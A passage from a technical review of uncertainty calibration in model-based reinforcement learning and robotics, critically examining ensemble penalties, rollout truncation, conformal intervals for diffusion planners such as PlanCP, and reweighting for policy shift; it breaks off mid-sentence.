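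The correction a dynamics model needs can grow with the length of the rollout. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, used a robot dataset to examine the released version of the Robotic World Model, a neural simulator of a four-legged robot that uses the disagreement among five networks as its uncertainty. In a calibrated normal forecast, 68% of outcomes lie within one standard deviation, but Singh found 16% at one step and 4.6% at 100 steps. Reaching 68% would require multiplying the model's uncertainty by 6.6 at one step, 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368 steps, so no single multiplier works for the whole rollout.

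Part of the cause is how the released code runs the ensemble. It feeds the average prediction back into all five networks at every step, so their disagreement at step 100 reflects one step of divergence instead of a hundred. Letting each network continue from its own predictions raised the coverage at 100 steps to 33%. The networks also output standard deviations, which the method discards. These were more than 1,800 times smaller than the errors. Singh traced this to the training loss, the squared error of a random draw from the predicted distribution. The expected loss is (μ − y)² + σ², which is lowest when σ is zero. Quantile recalibration could hardly correct such small standard deviations, because F(s′) would round to 0 or 1 on almost every transition and leave no curve to fit.

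Singh then fitted a separate multiplier for each horizon, using nine of the ten released 20-second episodes and testing on the tenth. With these multipliers, coverage within one standard deviation was close to its target at every horizon. Coverage within two standard deviations reached only 84% at 100 steps, against a nominal 95%, because large errors were more common than in a normal distribution. It is unclear from the data whether the released model had been trained on those same episodes. When Singh retrained models with two episodes held out at a time, the multipliers passed 72 of 180 checks on the unseen episodes, although pooled coverage within one standard deviation at 100 steps was 67%, almost exactly on target.

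## Using model uncertainty without a coverage guarantee

Many agents penalize, shorten or discard simulated rollouts using a number that tends to be large where the model is poor, rather than the model's exact probabilities. For this, the number may only need to rank worse predictions as more uncertain. Malik and colleagues similarly concede that a miscalibrated model can still rank actions correctly. If a planner needs only a ranking, calibrating the model is unnecessary. How far this holds depends on how the agent uses the number.

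### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

An agent that searches a learned model for high reward will find real opportunities, but it will also find the places where the model is wrong in its favour. This is called model exploitation. *MOPO* (2020), a method for learning a policy from a fixed log with no further trials, counters it by training the policy on a reduced reward,

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a),

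where u is the model's uncertainty and λ is a coefficient that someone has to choose. Its main theorem says that the resulting policy can do as well as any policy that keeps to states with small u. *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) spells out what such a penalty is meant to achieve: u should be at least as large as the model's true error at every state and action. That is a demand on scale, and a stricter one than calibration. Nobody knows the true error, so implementations use the disagreement within an ensemble of networks, and the theorem then serves as motivation more than as a guarantee.

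The penalty is subtracted from a reward, so its size matters as well as how it ranks the options. Suppose the warehouse robot has two tasks, A and B, with the same three routes. The model overestimates the reward by 2 points on the ramp and by 9 at the loading dock. In task A, u equals the overestimate, and in task B it is five times as large.

| Route | Predicted reward | Real reward | A, λ = 1 | B, λ = 1 | A, λ = 0.2 | B, λ = 0.2 |
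|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main aisle | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ramp | 14 | 12 | 12 | 4 | 13.6 | 12 |
| Loading dock | 18 | 9 | 9 | −27 | 16.2 | 9 |

The ramp is the best route. With λ = 1, the robot takes the ramp in task A but the main aisle in task B. With λ = 0.2, it takes the ramp in task B but the loading dock, the worst route, in task A. Task A needs a λ between 0.57 and 2 and task B needs one between 0.11 and 0.4, so no single value works for both, even though u ranks the routes perfectly in each. Choosing λ separately for each task would work, but it amounts to correcting the scale of u by trial and error.

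The usable range of λ can be about this narrow on a robot. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, added an ensemble and a MOPO-style penalty to the Robotic World Model, the simulator whose released version Singh later examined. Five prediction heads share one recurrent network, and u is the variance of their mean predictions. Each iteration of policy training runs 4,096 simulated robots for 100 steps. Li and colleagues tried several values of λ on ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and tested each policy outside the model.

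| λ | Behaviour outside the model |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | Collisions, unstable walking or no walking, despite high reward inside the model |
| 1.0 | Effective walking |
| 2.0 or more | Standing still or small, ineffective movements |

If u were five times larger, a λ of 1 would have the effect of a λ of 5, and the robot would stop moving. If u were five times smaller, the policy would exploit the model's errors.

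Singh's measurements suggest that a mismatch of this kind can occur within a single rollout. The released model's uncertainty needed a correction 4.7 times larger at 100 steps than at one step. The penalty in Li and colleagues' formula is a variance, so the ratio is squared, and a transition at step 100 would get about 1/22 of the penalty of one at step 1, relative to the squared error. If the model in Li and colleagues' experiments behaved like the released one, the penalty worked despite this mismatch. That would be evidence for the ranking view, although λ had been set by watching how the policies performed.

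Setting the penalty weight λ by trying out policies is awkward in offline learning, which is meant to avoid running bad ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge that λ needs careful tuning and may have to change from task to task. An uncertainty signal on a known scale would let an engineer choose λ from the logged data, before running a policy on the robot.

They also compared their method with four others on three simulated robots: an arm that reaches for targets, a walking humanoid and ANYmal D. Each method learned from logs recorded under random, half-trained, expert and mixed policies. MBPO-PPO is the clearest comparison because it trains the policy in the same way but without an uncertainty penalty. The methods differed most on the two walking tasks, where the policies trained without a penalty fell or collided. On the arm, the model-free baseline CQL and the older model-based methods were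 competitive, and a log with enough coverage made up for the missing penalty.

For the physical robot, Li and colleagues collected about an hour of data, or 180,000 transitions. They present the result as a walking policy learned without a physics simulator, but their appendix reports that the penalty alone did not make training fully stable and that adding simulated data with contact labels helped. The model needs these labels to predict some of the reward, and the real log lacks them. The real log also came from an expert policy that never fell, so a penalty that keeps the new policy close to the log keeps it close to an expert.

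### Stopping a rollout where the model is unreliable

An agent can avoid putting uncertainty and reward on a common scale by using uncertainty only to decide when to end a rollout. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) make the general case for this in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*. They work mainly with Dyna-style agents, in which a learned model generates artificial transitions and a model-free algorithm learns from them. The rollouts start from logged states and follow the current policy. Earlier methods fixed the rollout length in advance. Frauenknecht and colleagues argue that a model is good only in some regions, and that each rollout should stop when it leaves them.

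They start from a bound on model exploitation, proved by Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*. Let Δ be the worst error of the model inside the chosen region, measured as the total variation distance between the real and predicted next-state distributions (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event). Then the expected return of a rollout in the real environment is lower than the model's estimate by at most

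C = 2 r_max Σₜ γᵗ (t + 1) Δ,

where r_max is the largest reward and t runs over the steps of the rollout. The factor t + 1 is there because errors accumulate. A shorter rollout makes C smaller, and so does a region where Δ is smaller.

The bound explains the design but is too loose to certify a long rollout. With rewards between 0 and 1, no discounting and a Δ of 0.01, C is 1.1 over ten steps, where the largest possible return is 10. Over 100 steps, C is 101, which exceeds the largest possible return of 100. In practice, Δ is also unknown. The 2024 method, MACURA, replaces it with the average disagreement between pairs of networks in the ensemble, assuming that networks with enough capacity make different predictions where they are wrong.

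MACURA stops a rollout when this disagreement exceeds an adaptive threshold. In each round, the algorithm takes the 95% quantile of the disagreement after the first simulated step. The threshold is the average of these quantiles over all rounds so far, multiplied by a factor ξ. If every uncertainty were five times too large, the threshold would be too, and the rollouts would stop at the same points. MACURA would therefore be unaffected by the error that made the fixed penalty fail in task B.

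The scale still has to be set, through ξ, because a quantile doesn't show whether the most certain 95% of predictions are any good. Frauenknecht and colleagues used the same quantile and ten-step limit for every task but had to tune ξ for each. On a simulated humanoid, large values of ξ led to model exploitation. To their surprise, small values also destabilized learning, which they attributed to the agent overfitting to a narrow set of simulated states. Two fixed thresholds, 300 and 150, failed at different stages of training. They also report in the text that a purely rank-based filter did substantially worse, although the caption of the corresponding figure appears to credit the rank-based version. With ξ tuned, MACURA learned faster than two earlier Dyna-style methods on most of the MuJoCo tasks.

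Its successor is Infoprop, which Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, designed for longer rollouts. In the usual scheme, the TS1 version of PETS, the disagreement between networks acts as extra noise. On a simple random walk this made the simulated paths spread out much more than the real ones. Infoprop first merges the networks' predictions into one estimate of the environment's own noise. In one dimension, let A be the variance of that noise and D the variance of the disagreement. Once the model has produced a simulated next state, the variance that remains about the corresponding real state is

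AD / (A + D).

With A = 4, the remaining variance is 0 if the networks agree, 0.8 if D = 1 and 2 if D = 4. Infoprop continues the rollout from a state drawn with this variance, in a way that gives the simulated states overall only the estimated environmental noise. It also converts the variance into an entropy, which measures the information lost at that step, and adds up the entropies along the rollout.

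Infoprop ends a rollout if the entropy of a single step exceeds the 99% quantile of the entropies on logged transitions, or if the running total exceeds 100 times the 1% quantile of those entropies. Frauenknecht and colleagues used these settings for every task. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Infoprop allowed rollouts of up to 100 steps, compared with at most ten for MACURA, and its simulated states matched the logged ones more closely. Infoprop learned at least as well as MACURA on the main benchmark tasks, but was unstable on the humanoid. Frauenknecht and colleagues mainly suspect that the part of the agent that estimates values was overfitting.

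The 99% here is the share of logged transitions whose entropy is below the threshold, whatever their prediction errors, so it differs from the 99% of a conformal region. The model was also trained on these transitions, and ensembles tend to agree more on training data than on new data. Holding out some transitions would remove that bias, but the 99% would still describe only the model's entropy under past policies.

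Infoprop's single-step test depends only on the ranking of the entropy values, since any increasing transformation moves the threshold along with the values. The test on the running total also depends on their relative sizes, because the sum of ten small losses has to be comparable with one large loss. Infoprop further assumes that, inside the trusted region, the networks do not underestimate the environment's noise and have no systematic bias. The robot model that Singh examined would fail the first assumption because its standard deviations were far too small.

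Removing the disagreement helps when generating realistic practice data for an agent, but not when predicting a region that will contain the robot, because properties of the floor that the model has not learned are one reason the robot may end up somewhere else.

The 2026 paper presents no new experiments but describes hardware results from companion work. With Infoprop, the Mini Wheelbot, an unstable one-wheeled robot, learned to race better than a nonlinear model predictive controller after 11 minutes of real driving. Another method, Dyna-SAuR, trains a second policy to replace actions that would lead to failure or into uncertain regions. Frauenknecht and colleagues report that Dyna-SAuR cut failures by two orders of magnitude compared with methods that limit the expected number of failures, but that it gives no rigorous guarantee.

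*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses the same signal when training the model itself. Adjusting the length of training rollouts according to their uncertainty substantially reduced computation and kept accuracy comparable to that of fixed-length rollouts. A poor uncertainty ranking mostly wastes computation here, so this is one of the safer uses of an unchecked signal.

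### When the ranking itself fails

All these methods assume that uncertainty rises with error along a rollout. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found in *Biased Dreams* that this assumption can fail in models that learn from camera images. Such models compress each image into a latent state, a short vector of numbers, and predict the next latent state. Berger and colleagues tested the recurrent model used in the Dreamer family of agents and a variant with discrete latent states on four simulated control tasks, with five training runs each. From each run, they picked the ten most certain and the ten most uncertain starting states and used the model to predict 50 steps from each. They then replayed the actions in the real simulator to measure the true error.

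The error grew in both groups. The uncertainty stayed low for the familiar starting states. It began high for the unfamiliar ones but quickly fell to the same level, while the error kept growing. Berger and colleagues attribute this to the model drifting towards regions of latent space that its training data covers well, regardless of what the real system does. For example, the model might predict normal running for a robot that is about to fall. The predicted rewards were systematically too high, probably because the familiar regions are those where a trained agent does well.

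Neither a different λ nor a self-adjusting threshold can fix this, because the rollouts look most trustworthy after they have become inaccurate. Multipliers fitted for each horizon, like Singh's, could restore average coverage on logged runs, but they would apply the same correction to accurate and inaccurate rollouts, so an agent could not use them to decide which rollouts to discard.

### A conformal quantile of predicted values

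*DoublyAware* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025) uses the language of conformal prediction for what is in effect a ranking filter. Its agent controls a simulated Unitree humanoid. At each time step, the agent generates candidate plans three steps long, 24 from its current policy and the rest from a sampling-based planner. A learned function estimates the value of each plan. The nonconformity score is one minus the normalized estimate, so a plan with a high predicted value gets a low score. The agent discards the plans whose scores exceed the 95% quantile of all the candidates' scores.

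The rule computes the quantile from predictions for the same plans that the agent then filters, and never compares a prediction with a real outcome. With 100 candidates, it removes roughly the five with the lowest predicted values. If the model badly overestimates a plan's value, that plan gets an excellent score and stays.

Nguyen and colleagues claim that the surviving set contains the best trajectories with probability at least 95%. The conformal argument supports a much weaker claim, that if the candidates are exchangeable, a new one drawn in the same way has about a 95% chance of scoring below the threshold. This result depends only on how the scores rank, so it would hold even if the value estimates were random numbers. Even exchangeability is doubtful, because the candidates come from two different sources and the planner shifts its sampling towards high-scoring plans after every iteration.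 The robot also follows a plan selected for its high predicted value, so a guarantee for a typical candidate would not apply to it. There was no coverage guarantee for real outcomes before the filtering, and the filtering does not add one.

The filter may still help as a heuristic. The researchers judged that the full method sufficiently solved six of nine locomotion tasks, while the method it extends solved one. Much of that improvement may come from a second component, which constrains how the policy learns. Adding only the filter gave better results than the full method on crawling and stair climbing, though neither version solved those tasks. The filter seems unlikely to make a large difference, because the planner already weights plans by the exponential of their predicted value, so the worst 5% would have had little influence anyway.

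### Errors that do not change values

A more radical argument against calibration is that most errors in a model do not matter. If the warehouse robot's model predicts the wrong bay, but the robot would earn the same reward from either bay, the mistake costs nothing. Value-aware model learning therefore trains a model to predict the values of next states instead of the states themselves. For a value function V, one such loss is

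(E_model[V(s′)] − E_real[V(s′)])².

A model with zero loss gives the same one-step value estimates as the real environment, however strange its predicted states may be.

Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, ask whether the losses people minimize in practice lead to such a model. They call a loss "calibrated" if minimizing it also minimizes the loss one cares about. The term comes from statistical learning theory and here does not mean that stated probabilities match observed frequencies.

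Practical versions compare the value of one sampled model state with the value of one sampled real state. For a model that makes random predictions, this adds the variance of the model's values to the loss, so training favours models with too little randomness. Suppose the next state is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, and the model predicts the good state with probability q. A mismatch costs 100, so the expected loss is

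40q + 60(1 − q) = 60 − 20q.

This is smallest at q = 1, so the trained model predicts the good state every time and estimates the value as 10 when the true value is 6. The training loss that Singh found in the robot model had a similar defect.

Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by drawing at least two samples from the model and subtracting the estimated variance. In the example, the variance is 100q(1 − q), and subtracting it moves the minimum to the correct value, q = 0.6. They also show that training with the loss used by MuZero, a game-playing agent, can produce wrong values for individual states when the model is stochastic, even if it is perfect. They recommend training the value function with a standard method instead.

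They also prove that a deterministic model can be enough to give correct one-step values in a stochastic environment. In the example, a model that always predicts a state with value 6 would have zero loss, but it would be useless as a forecast because that state never occurs. In their experiments, stochastic models still performed better in some environments.

This saving can cause errors when the policy changes. V is the value function of a particular policy, and two bays that are worth the same under one policy may differ under the next. If the robot later learns to recharge in one of them, a model trained without a penalty for confusing the two will give a wrong estimate of the new plan's value. A model that predicts the states correctly distinguishes the bays whatever the policy.

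## PlanCP: conformal prediction with a diffusion planner

The models discussed so far mostly predict one step at a time, and a separate planner or policy chooses the actions. A diffusion planner generates the states and actions of an entire run together. This avoids the errors that build up in a step-by-step rollout, but it mixes the forecast and the decision in one output, which makes it harder to define a calibrated model. In *Conformal Prediction for Uncertainty-Aware Planning with Diffusion Dynamics Model*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tried to measure and reduce the uncertainty of such a planner. Their method, PlanCP, adds a quantile to the training loss and separately computes an interval for the planner's reward. Only the interval has a conformal guarantee, and that guarantee covers less than the paper claims.

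### How Diffuser plans

PlanCP builds on a planner called Diffuser. Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, represent a run as a table with one column per time step, which holds the state and the action at that step. During training, they add random noise to a logged table and teach a network to estimate the noise. The loss is

E‖ε − ε_θ(τⁿ, n)‖²,

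where τⁿ is the run after n rounds of added noise, ε is the noise and ε_θ is the network's estimate. To generate a run, Diffuser starts from a table of pure noise and removes a little of it in each round. In one round, the network looks only at neighbouring columns, so it can only make nearby steps consistent with each other. Over many rounds, this consistency spreads along the whole run. Diffuser can also join pieces of different logged runs. After training only on straight paths, it generated V-shaped ones by switching from one line to another where they crossed.

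Left alone, the model generates runs like those in the log. To turn it into a planner, Janner and colleagues sample from a reweighted distribution,

p̃(τ) ∝ p_θ(τ) h(τ),

where h is large for runs that serve the task. If the task is to earn reward, another network predicts the total reward of a noisy run, and each denoising round nudges the plan in the direction that raises the prediction. The agent carries out the first action and plans again. If the task is to reach a goal, Diffuser writes the start and goal states into the table after every round and lets the model fill in the rest, much as an image model fills in a missing part of a photograph. This is called inpainting.

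Janner and colleagues tested inpainting on Maze2D, a set of navigation tasks in which the agent earns reward only at the goal, which can be hundreds of steps away. A score of 100 matches a reference expert. Diffuser scored between 114 and 123 on the three mazes. MPPI, a planner that tries random action sequences, scored between 5 and 33, although it used the true dynamics.

These scores don't show that the forecasts are accurate. When Janner and colleagues used Diffuser as an ordinary dynamics model inside planners such as MPPI, the planners performed no better than random. They attribute Diffuser's success to the coupling of modelling and planning. The term "diffusion dynamics model" in PlanCP's title therefore overstates how well Diffuser works as a dynamics model.

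Conditioning on a goal can also make a calibrated model overconfident. Suppose half of the warehouse robot's logged runs towards a bay went over the ramp and half went along the aisle. The ramp runs reached the bay half the time and the aisle runs always did. A perfect model of this log, conditioned on ending at the bay, reproduces only the successful runs, so one plan in three uses the ramp. Half of these ramp plans fail when the robot carries them out, which is one plan in six overall. Inpainting treats a lucky outcome as something the robot can choose, so the problem disappears if the environment has no noise.

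### A quantile in the training loss

Sun and colleagues add one term to Diffuser's loss. For each logged run τᴱ in the training set they obtain a predicted run τ and compute the squared error ‖τ − τᴱ‖². They then take the ⌈(k+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of the k errors, the same rank as in split conformal prediction, and call it Ĉ. The planner's loss becomes

L = L_noise + 5Ĉ,

with α = 0.1. Picking an error from a sorted list is not a smooth operation, so they use a differentiable approximation to sorting.

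The new term changes which runs matter most in training. Every run influences an average, but an exact quantile depends on a single run. With 19 runs and α = 0.1, this is the run with the 18th smallest error, so Ĉ stays the same if the largest error grows from 10 to 1,000. The term therefore pushes the model to improve on fairly hard runs but not on the very worst. Because the sorting is approximate, neighbouring runs also have some influence.

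The term may also discourage variety. Suppose logged runs pass a shelf 1 metre to the left or 1 metre to the right, equally often. A model that picks a side at random matches the logged run half the time and is 2 metres off otherwise, so the 90% quantile of its squared errors is 4. A model that always predicts a path through the middle of the shelf has a squared error of 1 every time, so minimising Ĉ favours it. The value-aware losses that Voelcker and colleagues examined had a similar flaw, because they also compared one random prediction with one real outcome. How serious the flaw is here depends on how PlanCP produces the predicted run, which Sun and colleagues don't specify. If it starts from a lightly noised copy of the logged run, the flaw would matter less, because the copy already shows which side to take.

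PlanCP also includes a conformal lemma about the quantile. Given k + 1 exchangeable training runs, the error on any one of them is at most the quantile of the others with probability at least 1 − α. This holds if the training procedure treats all the runs alike, but it applies only to runs the model was fitted to. If a model memorized its training set, its training errors and Ĉ would all be zero. The lemma would still be true, but a region of zero width would miss practically every new run. Ĉ can be useful as a training penalty, but it does not guarantee coverage for new data.

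### An interval from real returns

Calibration is separate from training. Sun and colleagues run the finished planner in the environment, record the return of each run, and use 20% of the runs for calibration and 80% for testing. The interval goes from the ⌈(k+1)α⌉-th to the ⌈(k+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of the k calibration returns.

Unlike the filter of Nguyen and colleagues, this step uses real outcomes. Exchangeability is also plausible, since the same planner produces every run in the same environment. If the start states are drawn in the same way each time, the interval is a valid prediction for the return of one more run. (Sun and colleagues also allow rewards to come from their learned reward model. An interval built from those would cover predicted rewards instead of real ones.)

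The interval does not cover the planned trajectory or the error in the dynamics, because it is calculated without comparing predicted states with real ones. The same calculation would work just as well for a hand-written controller with no model. A robot could leave its predicted path on every run and still earn the usual reward, and a planner that failed completely every time would have an interval of width zero. Sun and colleagues nevertheless promise "coverage sets for the trajectory prediction with guaranteed coverage level" in their abstract, and they conclude from their experiments that the intervals can capture the dynamics model's prediction error. The interval also doesn't help someone who needs to judge a policy before running it, because the calibration data are runs of that policy.

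Coverage is also below the paper's target of at least 1 − α, or 90%, because Sun and colleagues cut off α at each end instead of α/2. With 19 calibration returns, their interval runs from the 2nd smallest to the 18th. A new return is equally likely to have any of 20 ranks, and 16 of them fall inside the interval, so coverage is 80%. With 30 returns, coverage is 24/31, or 77%, because rounding up raises the lower end. Cutting off α/2 at each end with 19 returns would give a 90% interval, running from the smallest return to the largest.

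PlanCP's algorithm ends by verifying the interval on the test set, a step that would reveal the difference, but the paper's main text does not report how many test returns fell inside the interval. According to an alternative abstract on the Stanford lab's website, Sun and colleagues assess the uncertainty sets by "comparing their coverage", but the published abstract does not include this statement.

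### Results on mazes and simulated robots

Sun and colleagues compared PlanCP with Diffuser on the three mazes and on six datasets from D4RL, a benchmark for learning from logged data. The D4RL datasets cover two simulated walking robots, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and the label after each robot's name describes the quality of the logged behaviour.

| Task | Reward, Diffuser | Reward, PlanCP | Interval width, Diffuser | Interval width, PlanCP |
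|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D U-Maze | 113.9 ± 3.1 | 116.4 ± 3.2 | 25.36 | 21.74 |
| Maze2D Medium | 121.5 ± 2.7 | 128.5 ± 2.5 | 9.08 | 10.22 |
| Maze2D Large | 123.0 ± 6.4 | 130.9 ± 5.6 | 71.12 | 70.71 |
| HalfCheetah Medium-Expert | 85.82 ± 6.91 | 87.44 ± 6.51 | 9.34 | 8.68 |
| Walker2d Medium-Expert | 108.22 ± 8.52 | 108.31 ± 8.07 | 1.10 | 2.56 |
| HalfCheetah Medium | 46.10 ± 0.96 | 46.26 ± 1.35 | 2.29 | 3.33 |
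| Walker2d Medium | 75.73 ± 19.59 | 77.08 ± 18.21 | 46.96 | 43.95 |
| HalfCheetah Medium-Replay | 37.34 ± 6.57 | 37.65 ± 6.29 | 13.66 | 12.98 |
| Walker2d Medium-Replay | 52.24 ± 24.44 | 54.53 ± 23.00 | 66.65 | 62.37 |

PlanCP has the higher mean reward in all nine rows, but the gains are small. On D4RL, every gain is less than a quarter of Diffuser's standard deviation over runs. The paper does not define the ± figures for Maze2D, but even if they are standard errors, no gain reaches twice the combined standard error. Still, if each row were a coin flip, the chance of nine improvements out of nine would be 1 in 512, so there may be a small real effect. The main text doesn't give the number of runs, which would be needed to test this properly. PlanCP also introduces a transformer-based reward model to guide the planner, and no experiment in the main text separates its effect from that of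 the quantile term.

PlanCP's advantage over Diffuser on D4RL also depends on which Diffuser scores are used. The PlanCP comparison uses the same Maze2D rewards for Diffuser that Janner and colleagues published, but different D4RL rewards. On Walker2d Medium-Replay, it lists 52.24, while Janner and colleagues reported 70.6. Their published scores average 71.1 over the six datasets, which is above PlanCP's 68.55. They also tested three Hopper datasets, which the PlanCP comparison leaves out.

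PlanCP's interval is narrower in six rows, by 1% to 14%, and wider in three. The increases are 13% on Maze2D Medium, 45% on HalfCheetah Medium and 133% on Walker2d Medium-Expert. Some of these differences may be due to chance. If returns were normally distributed and there were 30 calibration runs, the estimated width would have a standard error of about 16%, which is larger than any of the reductions.

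On two of the mazes, PlanCP's interval does not contain its mean reward. The mean is 116.4 on U-Maze, where the interval is [121.11, 142.85], and 128.5 on Medium, where it is [132.77, 142.99]. Sun and colleagues do not comment on this. An interval for a single return may miss the mean if a few runs go very badly. For example, if 9% of the U-Maze runs scored zero and the rest averaged 128, the mean would be about 116 and the 10% quantile would fall among the successful runs. Individual returns would then have a standard deviation of about 37, so the reported ± 3.2 would have to be a standard error. Diffuser's intervals miss its means on the same two mazes, though those means may come from different runs. If failed runs are the explanation, the interval excludes runs that are important for assessing safety.

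Sun and colleagues claim little about reward, writing that "performance improvement is a by-product of our approach and is not necessarily guaranteed". Their results suggest that a quantile term can be added to Diffuser's training without lowering its rewards. They also show one maze in which Diffuser failed to find a path and PlanCP succeeded. *Diffusion Model for Planning* (2024), a literature review, credits PlanCP with reducing uncertainty while maintaining performance. The evidence for maintained performance is reasonable, but the reduced uncertainty amounts to slightly less variable returns on most of the tasks.

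### Later work on calibrating diffusion planners

To calibrate a planner's forecasts, someone has to compare them with what actually happened. Hu, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *From Uncertain to Safe*, do this for a safety score. Their method, SafeDiffCon, uses a diffusion model to control physical systems such as fluids. For each logged control sequence in a calibration set, they measure the gap between the safety score s that the model predicts and the real one, and take a quantile Q of these gaps. They then tune the model and guide its sampling with the penalty

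max(s + Q − s₀, 0),

where s₀ is the highest safe score. A plan avoids the penalty only if the model predicts that it is safe with a margin of Q.

Hu and colleagues prove that the real score lies within Q of the predicted score with probability at least 1 − α, assuming that the test case is independent of the calibration set. The algorithm undermines this assumption because it computes Q from the calibration set, uses Q to adjust the model, and does this again while generating plans for a particular task. The final plans therefore depend on the calibration data, as they would if an engineer had used those data to choose between models.

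The formula that adjusts for the difference between logged and generated plans also has a problem. As printed, it multiplies each gap by a normalized weight, so with 100 equally weighted cases, every gap would shrink to a hundredth of its size. Weighted conformal prediction leaves the gaps unchanged and uses the weights to set how much each one counts. Another theorem in the paper uses the weights this way, so the formula may be a notation error.

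In the hardest test, SafeDiffCon had to steer smoke through a target opening while keeping it out of a danger zone. More than half of the training runs were unsafe. SafeDiffCon had no unsafe test runs, against 12% when Hu and colleagues set Q to zero, but the margin also cut the share of smoke reaching the target from 64% to 35%. Hu and colleagues describe SafeDiffCon as the only method to satisfy all the safety constraints, which is true across the three tasks together, though several other methods also had no unsafe runs on the other two. The shares of unsafe runs in their tables are all even percentages, which would fit 50 test runs per task. With no failures in 50 runs, the true rate could still be almost 6%. The main text does not report how often the real safety score fell within Q of the prediction.

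*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the trajectory region that PlanCP's abstract describes. Its system parks simulated cars and tractor-trailers using camera images. Like a diffusion model, the planner refines a noisy action sequence over several rounds, but it has no learned denoiser, and a separate world model predicts the motion. For each of 1,000 held-out runs, the method takes the largest normalized error over all time steps and pose coordinates. The 95% conformal quantile of these errors sets the width of a tube around the predicted path, so the guarantee applies to the whole path at once. The planner accepts only plans whose tubes satisfy the safety constraints.

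The remaining weakness is that the planner chooses its own actions, while the calibration runs follow recorded ones. In the tractor-trailer task, it examines 640 candidate plans per round. If the tube missed the real path for 5% of them, or 32 plans, the planner could favour those whose errors make them look better than they are. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not hold for all candidates simultaneously. It applies to the chosen plan only if that plan is exchangeable with the calibration runs.

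Kim and colleagues observed no safety violations in 288 trials, which puts the true rate below about 1% with 95% confidence for trials like these. When they removed the tube and checked only the predicted path, success on the tractor-trailer task fell from 82.3% to 72.9%, and unsafe episodes occurred in two of the three settings. This is better evidence for a conformal margin than PlanCP's interval widths are, because the margin changed what the vehicles did. But Kim and colleagues don't report how often the vehicles stayed inside their tubes. The vehicles also replanned after each short block of actions, whereas the proof covers only a plan carried out without replanning.

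Other recent work does without the conformal guarantee or uses diffusion differently. In *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion*, Xue, Kam and colleagues (2026) estimate a normal distribution around each generated trajectory from how sharply the model's probability falls off nearby. They then rescale the spread at each horizon to maximize the likelihood of held-out trajectories. On the longest pedestrian forecasts, rescaling improved the negative log-likelihood, a proper scoring rule, from −49.7 to −60.6 (lower is better). Rescaling improves the average fit but doesn't guarantee any level of coverage. In mazes, the spread determines how widely the planner searches around a suggested path, so an error in its scale would mainly make the search less efficient.

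*Safe Planning with Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses a diffusion model to generate calibration data rather than plans. The model learns how prediction errors vary with conditions and generates synthetic errors for the current conditions. The planner uses conformal regions enlarged to allow for differences between synthetic and real errors. The paper reports valid safety coverage in a simulator under several distribution shifts. On a real robot, coverage would depend on whether the regions were enlarged enough.

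## A fixed world model under a new policy

A dynamics model can pass a calibration test under one policy and fail it under another, even though neither the model nor the physics has changed. The policy determines which states the robot reaches and which actions it takes there, and therefore which predictions count towards the test. The warehouse robot's coverage fell from 90% to 72% because a new planner made half its moves on the ramp. Malik and colleagues' theorem on policy values likewise applies only if the model is calibrated on data from the policy under evaluation.

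A change of policy could not affect coverage if the nonconformity scores had the same distribution at every state and action, but few models come close to that. An engineer can still reuse old calibration data by weighting each logged error, with larger weights for actions that the new policy takes more often than the old one did.

### The ratio between two policies

Let d_b(s) be the share of time that the behaviour policy spends in state s, and π_b(a | s) the probability that it takes action a there. Let d_t and π_t be the same quantities for the target policy. The two policies produce transitions with probabilities

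d_b(s) π_b(a | s) T(s′ | s, a) and d_t(s) π_t(a | s) T(s′ | s, a).

The physics T is the same in both, so it cancels when we divide the second by the first:

w(s, a) = [d_t(s) / d_b(s)] × [π_t(a | s) / π_b(a | s)].

The first factor corrects for where the robot goes and the second for what it does there. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) derives this ratio for world models and points out that it does not include the next state. The weight of a move can therefore be known before its outcome.

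Suppose the warehouse robot made 10% of its logged moves on the ramp and drove fast on 20% of those. The new policy makes 50% of its moves on the ramp and drives fast on 60% of those. Both policies choose speeds the same way on the smooth floor.

| Move | Share of log | Share under new policy | State factor | Action factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth floor | 90% | 50% | 0.56 | 1 | 0.56 |
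| Ramp, slow | 8% | 20% | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Ramp, fast | 2% | 30% | 5 | 3 | 15 |

T cancels only if the physics is unchanged and the model's inputs include everything that affected both the logged choice of action and the outcome. Suppose human drivers recorded the log and drove fast only when the floor was dry, but the log does not record wetness. The new policy drives fast in all conditions, so its fast moves slip more often than the logged ones, and no function of the recorded state and action can correct for that. The corresponding assumption in medical statistics is called strong ignorability. Lei and Candès (2020) rely on it in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* to predict how a patient would have responded to the other treatment.

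The action factor is easy to compute when both policies are programs with known action probabilities. The state factor is harder, because it depends on which states the robot will reach under the new policy. Mittal and Gupta suggest estimating the whole ratio from state-action pairs alone, without outcomes from the new policy. This is less useful for a robot, because the state after one move is the starting state of the next. A recorded run of the new policy therefore already contains the outcomes, and an engineer could calibrate on them directly. Weighting saves real trials when both policies start from the same states and only the first move matters, since the state factor is then 1. An engineer could also estimate which states the new policy reaches by simulating it in the model, but then the model's errors would affect the weights.

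### Weighted conformal prediction

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to use the ratio in conformal prediction. Let V₁, …, V_n be the scores of the n calibration moves x₁, …, x_n, where each x is a state and an action. For a new move x, give the i-th score the probability

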